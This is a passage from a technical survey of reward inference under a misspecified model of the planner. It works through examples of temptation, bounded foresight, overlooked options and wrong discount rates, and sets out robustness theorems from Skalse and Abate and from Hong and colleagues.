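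To see what an observer can learn from these walks, suppose k = 1, a donut is worth 10 and the café is worth 24. The nearest donut store is 4 steps from the start, the one on the route is 5 steps away, and the café is 8 steps away, or 10 by the longer route.

| Where she is | Value of a donut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/5 = 2.0 | 24/9 = 2.7 (24/11 = 2.2 by the longer route) |
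| One step from the donut store on the route | 10/2 = 5.0 | 24/5 = 4.8 |

Alice sets off because 2.7 is more than 2.0, and gives in because 5.0 is more than 4.8. Beth knows that the direct route would end in a donut, so she chooses between the nearest donut at 2.0 and the longer route at 2.2.

An observer who assumes a naive hyperbolic planner, and knows k and the value of a donut, can infer from Alice's walk that she values the café roughly twice as much as the donut she ate. She would have gone to the nearest donut store if the café were worth less than 18 to her, and would have kept walking if it were worth more than 25. An observer who assumes constant discounting has to attribute the walk to noise whichever place she prefers, because someone who wanted a donut would have gone to the nearer branch. An observer who looks only at where she ate will conclude that she prefers donuts.

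The observer that Evans and colleagues built is given much less information. It starts with a range of possibilities for what the agent likes, what it believes, how steeply it discounts and how noisy it is, and for whether it is naive, sophisticated or neither. From Alice's walk, it infers that she is either very noisy or naive, and that if she is naive, she likes the café only somewhat more than the donut store. In another test, it saw three walks, two ending at the donut store and one following Beth's detour to the café, and gave a 59% probability, not far above even, that the agent prefers the café. An observer that did not consider time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the detour as noise, which also made its predictions vaguer. The inferred preference therefore depended on the types of planner each observer considered.

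A false belief can also explain a person's route. Suppose Beth's route passes a closed noodle shop. She may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. Her route is evidence that she likes noodles if she believed the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if she knew it was closed.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. They showed 120 people one of the two walks, after two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. These people gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Another group, who saw no earlier walks and wrote their own explanations, more often suggested a false belief or a liking for one branch over the other. The model's three highest-scoring explanations were the same as this second group's. Temptation scored lower without the earlier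 walks because it accounts for the walks only if the café's value falls in a narrow range, as in the example above.

For the set of three walks, 54% of 50 people thought the agent preferred the café. The paper gives a 95% margin of error of 7 percentage points, but it should be about 14 for 50 single answers, so the result doesn't show that most people would infer this preference. It does suggest that many people don't assume an agent prefers the option it chooses more often. Evans and colleagues call for ways to evaluate such methods that don't rely on people's judgments.

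### Changing one part of the planning rule

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated many biases in a common format, so they could measure how much each one costs an observer who knows about it and one who doesn't. They started from the Bellman update, the rule that many planners use to work out what each situation is worth:

new V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ × old V(s′) ]

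For each action, the planner adds the reward of the next step to the discounted value of wherever that step leads, averages over the possible outcomes, and keeps the result for the best action. If all values start at zero, one update takes in only the next reward, and each further update looks one step further ahead. An optimal planner repeats the update until the values stop changing. Chan and colleagues made biased planners by altering one part of the rule at a time:

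| Altered part | Resulting bias |
|---|---|
| max | Chooses better actions more often, but not always (Boltzmann) |
| P | Misjudges its control over events, or is too optimistic or pessimistic |
| r | Responds less and less to larger gains and losses, and weighs losses differently from gains |
| The sum of present and future reward | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
| γ, or the number of updates | Cares too little about later rewards, or ignores everything beyond h steps |

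They also included hyperbolic discounting, but in a form that would never produce Alice's walk. Under their update, a single reward R that is d steps away has the value R / (1 + k × R × d), so the agent prefers the option with the lower 1/R + k × d. Adding the same delay to two options raises both sums equally and cannot reverse the choice, so the experiments cover steep discounting but not temptation.

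The first environment was a set of 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Three of the states gave rewards, and each reward could be one of four sizes, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The observer saw up to 30 steps of behaviour and updated by exact Bayesian inference. Chan and colleagues scored it by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower scores are better. An observer that ignored the behaviour and gave all 64 functions the same probability would score ln 64, or about 4.16.

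When the observer knew the agent's exact bias, every type of bias except the altered response to gains and losses had at least one setting that led to better inference than optimal behaviour did. Strong optimism was the most informative, followed by treating an action's possible outcomes as almost equally likely, and then Boltzmann noise with β = 10. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the biases because it uses the best setting of each, and many other settings made inference worse.

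### Why the same bias can help one observer and mislead another

A biased agent's behaviour can reveal more about its rewards than an optimal agent's. In one example, an agent crosses a small grid of slippery ice with holes in it to reach one of two prizes. The farther prize is worth 4, and the nearer one is worth either 0 or 1. An optimal agent goes round the hole to the farther prize in both cases, so its path doesn't reveal what the nearer prize is worth. An agent that looks only five steps ahead heads for the nearer prize if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so an observer who knows how far ahead it looks can tell the two cases apart.

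The same kind of walk misleads an observer who assumes a Boltzmann planner. From some starting points, an agent that looks at most four steps ahead can see only the nearer prize and heads straight for it. A Boltzmann agent with unlimited foresight would be likely to do that only if the farther prize were worth little more than the nearer one, so the observer draws that conclusion, just as at the fork. An observer who knows the agent's horizon learns from this walk only that the nearer prize is worth something, and remains uncertain about the farther one's value.

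Chan and colleagues found the same benefit of a known bias in a simulated driving task. The driver wanted to move into a lane with two slower cars in it while keeping up its own speed, and the observer had to infer which of four weights the driver put on speed. Drivers who looked seven steps ahead merged between the two cars in much the same way whatever the weight. Drivers who looked three or five steps ahead also merged if they cared little about speed, but if they cared enough, they went off the road to overtake the front car. The observer's log loss was 1.383 with a horizon of seven steps, 0.824 with five and 0.690 with three. An observer who ignored the behaviour would have a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386, so the observer learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted driver.

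An observer would score almost exactly the other two figures if a five-step horizon separated one of the four weights from the other three and a three-step horizon split them into two pairs. So even in the best case, the bias revealed little more than which side of a threshold the driver's weight was on.

In theory the advantage can be much larger. Suppose one action is worth θ, a positive whole number, and the other is worth 0. An optimal agent always takes the first action, whatever θ is. A Boltzmann agent takes it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−βθ)), which is different for every θ. Chan and colleagues use this to prove that a Boltzmann agent's policy can identify the reward completely when an optimal agent's policy gives no information about it. But the proof assumes that the observer knows the exact probabilities. With β = 1, the agent takes the first action 99.3% of the time if θ = 5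 and 99.8% of the time if θ = 6, so an observer would need hundreds of choices to tell them apart.

Chan and colleagues then gave the observer a fixed Boltzmann model with β = 10, whatever the agent's real bias was. In both the random problems and the driving task, the resulting increase in log loss was far larger than the differences between correctly modelled biases. In the worst cases, the observer did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour, which is possible because log loss penalises confident errors heavily. In the random problems, an observer that gives the true reward function a probability of 1% has a log loss of 4.6, compared with 4.16 for one that ignores the behaviour. Fixing β at 10 probably caused some of the increase, because an observer that estimated β from the behaviour could have treated a strongly biased agent as a noisy one and drawn weaker conclusions.

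An observer can avoid most of the error in inferring intent with an imperfect model of the person's bias. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann noise. Modelling a short horizon as steep discounting also helped, as did modelling steep discounting as a short horizon. The observer still needs a precise model of the bias to learn more from biased behaviour than from optimal behaviour.

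The newest evidence from people suggests that assuming the wrong planning horizon can also do little harm to the inferred reward, even when it makes predictions less accurate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* tested 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a highway. Allowing for limited foresight raised the share of actions predicted correctly from 55% to 65% on the first task and from 63% to 72% on the second. But the rewards inferred with and without that allowance had an average correlation of about 0.75 on the first task and 0.86 on the second, compared with about 0.80 to 0.88 for two runs of the same method, which differ only by chance.

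One possible reason is that each planner in this study adds up rewards for a few steps and then uses a learned estimate of what comes later, whereas the agent on the ice gives no value to anything it can't reach in time. Neither the agreement nor the better prediction proves that either reward is right. A program that copied people's actions without inferring any reward predicted 69% and 79% of them, more than either method did.

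### Choosing well from a shorter list

A person can also plan well among the options they notice and still mislead an observer who thinks they noticed more. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack on the shelf that contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

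The error comes from the denominator of the Boltzmann formula:

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β × r_θ(c)) / Σ exp(β × r_θ(c′)), summed over every option c′ in C

Here c is the option the agent chose, θ is the intent, and C is the choice set, the options the agent chose from. If the shopper noticed only the flashy pack, the fraction is 1 for every θ, and the robot can learn nothing about θ from the purchase. If the robot includes the cheap pack in C anyway, the fraction is larger for values of θ that make the flashy pack more attractive, and the robot treats the purchase as evidence for those values.

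Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by how the agent's real list differs from the observer's, and by whether the agent noticed the best option on either list. They leave out cases in which the agent picks something that is not on the observer's list, because the observer would then know that its model was wrong. In their simulations, a person demonstrates a path through a grid with patches of lava, and a robot infers how much the person minds lava and how much they mind taking longer. Regret is the reward the robot loses by acting on what it inferred from the wrong list instead of the right one. Each figure is an average over 24 cases:

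| Best option | How the lists differ | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | The observer's list lacks some of the agent's options | 0.04 |
| On both lists | The observer's list adds options that the agent overlooked | −0.04 |
| On both lists | Each list has options that the other lacks | −0.001 |
| Overlooked by the agent | The observer's list adds options that the agent overlooked | 0.23 |
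| Overlooked by the agent | Each list has options that the other lacks | 2.06 |

When the agent noticed the best option, the errors were mild. Suppose the shopper had bought the better pack and overlooked a worse one. The robot would wrongly assume the shopper had rejected the worse pack, but correctly infer that the shopper liked it less. Assuming too many options can therefore help, as the negative regret in the second row indicates.

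The first two rows also cancel exactly. If the agent would choose the same option from either list, swapping its actual list with the one the observer assumes turns any loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues use this to prove that expected regret is zero when each pair of lists is equally likely in either order. Real observers may make one kind of error more often. For example, a robot with a full map or a shop's inventory is more likely to assume the agent has too many options than too few.

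Errors become more serious when the agent has overlooked the best option, as the shopper did. Freedman and colleagues tested a realistic case in which the person considers only paths that end at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests a place to stop. The robot treats the goal as one feature among several, so it also considers a path that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. The person's best path to the goal is long and crosses lava. The robot assumes the person considered the safer path and rejected it, and this one extra option leads to a regret of 0.67.

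In the worst case, the robot inferred the opposite of the truth. The person knew of only two paths, both bad, and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of paths lacked the other bad one but contained several that were shorter and had less lava. The chosen path was the longest on the list and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long walk and lava. When the list included the other bad path, the robot correctly inferred that the person disliked lava, but still inferred that they preferred a longer walk.

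Such reversals were rare. The median regret was zero for every kind of error, and a single case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of the 2.06 in the last row. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a long list of options, which is more likely to include the ones the agent really rejected. This protects against reversals, but it also leads to more errors like the one with the peanuts and makes the agent less likely to reveal the mistake by choosing something that isn't on the list.

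Assuming a person has more options than they do can also make an observer overconfident. Freedman and colleagues report that it tended to have the opposite effect in their simulations, but this can't be true in general. The shopper's purchase, for example, carries no information, so a robot that draws any conclusion from it is overconfident.

### How observers misread what people overlook

In most of these examples, the agent failed to see something good and the observer concluded that it did not want it. This happened with the farther prize on the ice, the cheaper peanuts and the path around the lava. When an agent overlooks something bad, the observer may make the opposite error and conclude that the agent likes it or doesn't mind it. The driver who overlooks ice in Banerjee and colleagues' study is a partial example. An observer model that allowed for inattention could recover which things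 a simulated driver tended to ignore, in some scenes from about 12 minutes of driving. In the grid version, it recovered a tendency to overlook traffic cones more accurately than one to overlook parked cars, because the penalty for hitting a parked car usually made the driver pay attention anyway. Banerjee and colleagues assumed that the rewards were known and have not yet tested the method on people.

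Third, when a person overlooks a difference between two options, the observer infers that the person is indifferent to it. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies this in the comparisons that companies use to train language models, where a person sees two answers and picks the one that seems better. The standard method assumes that the log odds of the person's choice equal the difference in reward. Xing multiplies that difference by the person's attention to it and adds a term for default tendencies, such as favouring a familiar format. If a subtle error lowers one answer's reward by 4 but attention is 0.05, people prefer the better answer 55% of the time, and the standard method infers a difference of 0.2.

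Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C are truly worth 2, 1 and 0. A majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C, but the difference between B and C is the easiest to notice, so B wins that comparison by much more. If the log odds are ε, ε and 5ε, for a small ε, the standard method gives B a score of about 3.3ε and A only 2.7ε. Collecting more votes would not correct this. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, contain more inconsistencies of the kind uneven attention produces than chance would explain. Voters with different tastes could also produce them, so inattention may not be the cause.

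Economists have found such errors in real purchases. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) estimated households' attitudes to risk with and without the assumption that they consider every option. Dropping this assumption changed the estimated risk aversion of both types of household in the study, but in opposite directions. An observer therefore can't correct for overlooked options by adjusting everyone's estimate the same way.

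Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose*, showed how to tell inattention from preference using choices alone. Someone who compares all the available insurance plans should be as likely to switch when their own plan becomes $100 more expensive as when every other plan becomes $100 cheaper. Someone who isn't looking at the other plans will respond only to the change in their own. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested their method in a laboratory, where people chose from known subsets of ten goods. From the choices and prices, the method accurately recovered how often each good had been available and what people preferred. Standard models that assumed everyone saw all ten goods gave inaccurate estimates of how people respond to prices.

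Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then studied Medicare Part D, the US public programme for prescription drug insurance, in which more than 90% of members tend to keep their existing plan. A model that assumes full attention explains this by treating switching as very burdensome. It predicts that automatically moving people to cheaper plans would achieve nothing, because they would opt back into their old ones. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's model attributes much of the staying to inattention. It predicts that moving everyone would bring almost no benefit on average, because getting used to a new plan is still a burden, but that moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large benefits.

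## What can be proved about inference from a wrong planner model

The damage from a wrong planner model has varied widely. An observer who misjudged an agent's search budget could often still identify the gem the agent wanted, while one who ignored inattention concluded that people find it very burdensome to switch insurance plans. Simulations cannot cover every planner, and studies of people rarely reveal what those people wanted, so some researchers have tried to prove which mismatches are harmless. Two groups' conclusions seem to conflict. One warns that tiny mismatches can ruin the inference, while the other expects better models of people to steadily improve the inferences.

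### When an inferred reward counts as right

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a planner as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, which is the probability of each action in each situation. The observer assumes a function f, but the agent really uses g. If the agent's reward is R\*, the observer sees the policy g(R\*) and infers a reward R_H that would explain it:

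f(R_H) = g(R\*)

The observer knows the policy exactly, as if after unlimited observation, so bad luck with the data plays no part.

Skalse and Abate ask whether R_H and R\* belong to the same equivalence class, not whether they are equal, because many rewards fit the same behaviour even when the assumed planner is right. The weaker of their two definitions of equivalence requires the rewards to have the same optimal policies. The stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters to a robot that can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among the rest. Two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when three kinds of change can turn one into the other. The first multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The second is shaping, which adds a bonus for arriving in a state and subtracts a matching amount for leaving it. The third moves reward between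 the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

The assumed planner f is robust to g if every reward that the observer could infer is equivalent to the agent's true one, whatever the true one is. The definition also requires that the observer would be right if there were no mismatch, and that the agent never behaves in a way that f rules out. Most of the results then follow from one lemma. If f meets the first of these requirements, it is robust to a different planner g if and only if

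g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R

where t is some change that always turns a reward into an equivalent one. A mismatch is harmless, in other words, exactly when the agent acts as the assumed planner would act for an equivalent reward.

### What each standard planner tolerates

An observer who assumes an optimal agent cannot tolerate any mismatch. Two rewards with the same optimal policies give an optimal agent the same set of best actions, so f(t(R)) always equals f(R), and the lemma allows no g other than f. Even without a mismatch, optimal behaviour doesn't reveal how the agent ranks suboptimal policies.

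A Boltzmann agent reacts to something that makes no difference to its preferences. If all its rewards double, it becomes more consistent but still ranks everything in the same order. This leaves room for harmless errors. Skalse and Abate proved that a Boltzmann observer finds the right optimal policies if and only if, in every situation,

argmax P(a | s) = argmax Q(s, a)

The theorem requires the actions the agent takes most often to be exactly its best ones. How it spreads its mistakes over the other actions doesn't matter. The agent must also take every action at least occasionally, though Skalse and Abate expect most algorithms to treat an action that never occurs as a rare one.

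Ranking all policies correctly is much harder. A Boltzmann observer does so only if the agent is also Boltzmann-rational and the observer is wrong about nothing except β. The agent's β may depend on its reward function as a whole, as when someone concentrates harder because more is at stake, but it must be the same in every situation. Suppose a person faces one of two choices each day, with equal probability. A mistake loses 2 units of reward in the first and 3 in the second. The person's β is 1 in the first choice but 0.5 in the second, which comes late in the evening. An observer who assumes β = 1 throughout will infer losses of 2 and 1.5. It identifies the better option in both choices, but a robot that relied on these estimates and could prevent only one of the mistakes would prevent the one with the smaller loss.

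| Assumed planner | Finds the right optimal policies if | Ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | there is no mismatch | no guarantee, even without a mismatch |
| Boltzmann | the agent's likeliest actions are always its best ones | only β is wrong |
| Maximum entropy | no simple condition | only the weight on randomness is wrong |

The maximum-entropy agent can fail the condition in the second row. It may prefer an action that leaves room for later mistakes over the highest-value action, like the traveller who avoids tight connections. A Boltzmann observer can therefore infer the wrong best route from a maximum-entropy traveller, although the two formulas look alike.

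In their longer paper on partial identifiability, Skalse and Abate argue that other planners probably tolerate the same kind of error. If a planner ignored the scale of its rewards, halving them repeatedly would never change its behaviour. If its behaviour also varied smoothly with the reward, it would have to act the same for every reward as it does when all rewards are zero. So any planner that responds smoothly to its rewards must also respond to their scale, and an observer can misjudge the scale without misjudging the ranking.

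### Three actions

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between three actions with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and its choices have no later effects. It picks at random 15% of the time and otherwise takes the best action, so it takes the three actions with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The observer assumes a Boltzmann planner with β = 1. Under that model, the difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities:

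first minus second = log(0.9 / 0.05) ≈ 2.9

second minus third = log(0.05 / 0.05) = 0

The true differences are 1 and 1. The observer identifies the best action, as the theorem guarantees, but it wrongly rates a policy that takes the first action a quarter of the time and the third action otherwise above one that always takes the second. The mixed policy earns 0.5 on average, and the other earns 1. A robot that relied on the observer's estimates and could not perform the first action would have no basis for choosing between the other two. If the agent's mistakes favoured the third action over the second, with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04, the theorem would still apply, but this robot would choose the third action, which is the worst.

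If an agent mistakenly takes the second and third actions equally often, no observer can learn from its behavior how the two rank in value. An observer with the right planner model would remain uncertain, but the Boltzmann observer takes the equal frequencies as evidence of equal value.

If the agent had been Boltzmann-rational with β = 2, the observer would have inferred rewards of 4, 2 and 0, up to a constant, and ranked every policy correctly. The observer at the fork was not protected from ranking errors in this way because its list of candidate rewards left out such multiples of the true reward.

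### A slightly wrong discount rate or model of the world

The best action depends on how the agent discounts the future and on what its actions lead to. Skalse and Abate proved that none of the three standard planners is robust to an error in the observer's model of either, however small. The result for discounting covers any planner whose behaviour doesn't change under reward shaping, and the result for the dynamics covers any planner whose behaviour doesn't change when reward moves between the outcomes of an action. Almost every planner that discounts by a constant factor meets both conditions.

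The fork shows why a small error in the discount factor can matter so much. Suppose the agent values the right-hand prize at 4 and has a discount factor of 0.88 per step, so turning right is worth 0.88² × 4, or about 3.10. The observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9 but is correct about everything else. If the observer knows that the prize is the only reward on the right, it infers that the agent values the prize at 3.10 / 0.81, or about 3.82, which is less than 5% too low.

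Now suppose the observer also allows for the road on the right being pleasant or unpleasant in itself, with an immediate reward of x. Any combination with

x + 0.81θ = 3.10

then fits the agent's behaviour perfectly. One of these is a prize worth 100 at the end of a road that costs 77.9. For an agent that discounts by 0.88, that combination makes turning right worth about −0.5, so the agent ought to go left for the prize worth 1. Had the observer assumed 0.88, every combination that fitted would have agreed that right was better. Larger amounts that nearly cancel make the error larger, so a limit on the error in the discount rate sets no limit on the error in the reward.

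Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain the discount result with a similar detour, and illustrate the effect of wrong dynamics with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to step right on this grid lands directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Consider two possible rewards:

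| Move | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |

On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns 1 on average under both rewards and trying to go left earns −1, so an agent with reward A and an agent with reward B both try to go right. If the ground were firm, so that every step went straight, reward A would favour going right and reward B would favour going left. An observer who wrongly believes the ground is firm sees the same behaviour from both agents, so it has to infer the same reward for both and will be badly wrong about at least one of them.

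Even an observer who knows that the grid is slippery can't tell from this behaviour what the agent would want on firm ground. So part of the difficulty with new environments is ambiguity that would remain even with a perfect planner model. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites proofs that watching a maximum-entropy agent under as few as two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can remove this ambiguity.

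Prior knowledge about the reward can also help. If the observer knows that only one transition carries a reward, a wrong discount rate does not harm the inferred optimal policies, because the discount rate then doesn't affect which policies are optimal. Most restrictions on the reward help less. For example, an observer who knows that reward depends only on the state and the action can rule out reward B, but the inferred reward can still contain large shaping terms that cancel only under the wrong dynamics.

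### How fast the error grows

So far we have treated an inferred reward as either right or wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how large the error is and whether it shrinks as the planner model improves. Their observer knows the form of the reward but not its parameters θ, and picks the value θ̂ that makes the observed actions most likely. They measure the reward error as the squared distance between θ̂ and the true θ\*, and the planner mismatch as the KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the assumed behaviour.

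Their first, discouraging result applies when actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed planner and any set of observed actions, there is a person who differs from the assumed planner by as little as one likes, but whose parameters the observer gets wrong by at least half the possible range. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. High numbers earn more if the parameter θ is near 1, and low numbers earn more if it is near 0. This person's θ is near 0, but they hugely overvalue a tiny interval around 1, so they pick 1. The observer sees only that choice and infers that θ is near 1.

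The person stays close to the assumed planner only if the interval is so narrow that they would hardly ever pick a number inside it. The example therefore needs an unlikely observation as well as a strange person. Hong and colleagues require each observed action to be the person's single most likely one, but when actions are continuous, even the most likely number can lie in a region the person almost never chooses from. The researchers consider such cases improbable in practice.

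Their second result is a limit on the average error:

average of ‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2 / c) × D(true behaviour, assumed behaviour)

Here D is the KL divergence between what a person with parameters θ\* does and what the observer expects of such a person, averaged over the situations the person meets. The limit requires behaviour to be strongly log-concave in θ, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downward by at least some fixed amount c as θ changes.

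With unlimited data, this follows from a short argument. Let the loss of a value θ be the average of −log P(action) under the observer's model. The observer picks the value with the lowest loss, θ̂. Since the loss curves upward by at least c, the loss at θ\* exceeds the loss at θ̂ by at least (c/2) × ‖θ̂ − θ\*‖². No model can have a lower loss than the person's own action probabilities, and the loss at θ\* exceeds that minimum by exactly D, so it exceeds the loss at θ̂ by at most D. The squared error is therefore at most (2/c) × D.

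This argument uses only the curvature of the observer's own model, which the observer can check without knowing how the person plans. Hong and colleagues also assume that the person's behaviour is log-concave. Their published proof appears to average one term over the wrong distribution, but the result still holds.

In the fork example, this limit is tight for one agent and uninformative for the other. Suppose the observer considers every value of θ from 0 to 4, and the true value is 4. Then c is about 0.057. For the agent that discounts by 0.88, D is 0.00095, so the error can be at most 0.18, which matches the actual error to two decimal places. For the agent that looks only one step ahead, D is 1.16 and the limit is 6.4, which is more than the whole range. The observer infers a value of 0, an error of 4, which is within the limit.

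Log-concavity roughly requires that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it doesn't become more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a grid of nine cells. Going up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ, and is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6. Someone who keeps going up reveals that θ is far from 5, but not whether it is above or below. A slight mismatch between the assumed and actual planner could then move the observer's estimate from one end of the range to the other.

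They also derive limits for particular biases. If a person discounts by γ\* and the observer assumes γ̃, then

D ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*))

The divergence thus goes to zero as the error in the discount rate does, and the same is true of errors about the dynamics. But the formula is of little use for predicting the actual error. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it allows a divergence of 500. An observer who knew nothing and assumed all five actions were equally likely would have a divergence of at most 1.6.

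### Tests on simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues therefore measured the errors in simulations. In the first, a simulated person crosses a small grid, avoiding lava, to reach a goal worth 3. A nearer stopping place is worth 1. Steps go astray 30% of the time, and the observer must infer the value of the goal. The person either underestimates how often steps go astray or discounts the future too steeply. Underestimating the risk makes them too willing to take the long route, while steep discounting makes them settle for the stopping place.

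In all three layouts of the grid, small divergences led to small errors in the inferred value. The size of the bias predicted these errors less well. In one layout, the reward error grew quickly as the person's beliefs became less accurate, but the divergence also grew quickly. How much a bias changes a person's behavior therefore matters more to an observer than how large the bias is.

The second test used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position from how the player flew. Some simulated players misjudged the power of the engines, and others had not finished learning the game. Again, the error in the inferred position tended to be larger when the divergence was larger.

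For the third test, ten people played a simplified version of the game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. The researchers trained a program to imitate all ten and treated it as the true human planner. They then gave the observer a series of models that began with a near-optimal player and mixed in increasing shares of the imitation program. The error in the inferred position shrank as that share grew.

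These results are encouraging, but the third test improves the observer's model in an unusually safe way, by adding more of the correct model to it. A researcher who adds one realistic bias and leaves out another can't be sure that the change will help. Each test also involves only one unknown number, and the theory assumes that a single value of θ fits the data best, which rules out the kind of ambiguity that caused the problem in the unpleasant road example.

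### Measuring the error by what the reward recommends

Skalse and Abate object to the distance between reward parameters that Hong and colleagues use. The rewards (2, 1, 0) and (200, 100, 0) are far apart by this measure, even though they rank every policy the same way. A small distance also doesn't show that the inferred reward is safe to act on, because (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) are very close but lead to opposite choices.

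They use a distance called STARC instead. To remove everything that doesn't affect the ranking of policies, the calculation finds, for each reward, the smallest reward that differs from it only by shaping and by moving reward between outcomes, then rescales that reward to length 1. The STARC distance is half the ordinary distance between the two rescaled rewards. It is 0 if the original rewards rank all policies alike, 1 if they rank them in opposite order, and about 0.7 if the rescaled rewards are at right angles, which is roughly the case for unrelated rewards. A small distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, measured as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies.

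In the three-action example, removing shaping means subtracting the average. The true reward becomes (1, 0, −1) and the inferred one becomes about (1.9, −1, −1). These vectors are 30 degrees apart, so their STARC distance after rescaling is 0.26. If only β is wrong, the distance is 0.

Skalse and Abate's earlier results about the discount rate and the dynamics still hold after this change. With the standard planners, any error in either one, however small, means that the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be within a STARC distance of less than 0.5 from the true reward. The slippery grid shows why the bound is 0.5. If an agent would behave the same way under two opposite rewards, which are a distance of 1 apart, any inferred reward is at least 0.5 away from one of them.

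Even if a mismatch changes the agent's behaviour only slightly, there is no guarantee that the observer will infer approximately the right reward. This holds for every planner whose behaviour varies smoothly with the reward. Suppose a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 prefers tea to coffee by 0.02, so it chooses tea 50.5% of the time. If some habit makes it choose coffee one percentage point more often, the observer will infer the opposite preference, and the STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards will be the maximum of 1.

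Skalse and Abate proved that considering only rewards above a certain size does not exclude such nearly indifferent agents, because a reward can be large and consist almost entirely of shaping, with only a tiny real preference underneath. For a Boltzmann observer, it would work to restrict what is left after removing the shaping. If the agent's real preferences are neither too weak nor too strong, rewards with clearly different rankings always lead to measurably different behaviour.

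A wrong β can still cost something even though it leaves the ranking intact. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a limit for maximum-entropy agents whose reward is a weighted sum of known features:

loss ≤ (true β / assumed β − 1)² × K

where K depends on the reward and the environment. The loss arises because a robot that plans with a rescaled reward acts too randomly or too consistently, and these agents value randomness for its own sake. Being wrong about β by 10% costs at most 0.01 × K, and being wrong by 20% costs at most 0.04 × K. More demonstrations do not remove this loss. The proof holds only for very small errors. With the settings of the paper's own experiments and a reward vector of length 1, it covers errors in β of up to about five parts in a million. Small departures from an optimum usually have second-order costs, so the pattern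 probably extends further, but the theorem doesn't say how far.

### Why the proofs point in different directions

Hong and colleagues conclude that developing better models of people will improve the inferred rewards, while Skalse and Abate conclude that it may be prohibitively difficult to guarantee accurate inferences about real people. Their theorems are compatible, and much of the difference between their conclusions comes from how much the observer already knows about the reward. When the reward had one unknown number, using a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.88 led to an error of less than 5% at the fork. With a second unknown, the possible error had no limit.

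However, an observer would be unlikely to choose the most extreme rewards that fit. Few people would explain a right turn by a prize worth 100 and a road with a penalty of 77.9 if a prize worth 3.82 explains it as well. Under Skalse and Abate's definition, an assumed planner is not robust if even one pair of rewards leads to a wrong inference, however far-fetched the pair. They point out that this definition can be relaxed. Suppose the true reward has a 95% probability of belonging to a set of simple rewards, and the observer always picks from that set when something in it fits. If the assumed planner is robust within the set, the observer will be right at least 95% of the time. Someone would still have to show that a planner with the wrong discount rate is robust within a realistic set of rewards.

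The STARC distance also treats a reversed preference between tea and coffee as a complete failure, even if the agent hardly cares. A robot that brought coffee would reduce this agent's reward by 0.02. This relative measure is appropriate when nobody knows the scale of the agent's rewards, since a difference of 0.02 might then be all the agent cares about. It is too severe when the robot also makes decisions that matter a hundred times more and gets those right.

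The effect of a wrong planner model depends most on where the robot will use the inferred reward. A Boltzmann observer has some protection in the environment where it watched the agent. Whatever discounting and dynamics it assumes, the best policy under those assumptions and the inferred reward takes the agent's most frequent action in each situation. The observer who believed in the costly road and the prize worth 100 would still turn right at the fork, because it would plan with the same wrong discount factor of 0.9 and the two errors would cancel. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves a related result for maximum-entropy agents. As long as the dynamics and the discount rate stay fixed, all rewards that explain the behaviour agree about how much better one policy is than another. If the agent is not a maximum-entropy planner, though, these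 rewards may all give the same wrong comparison.

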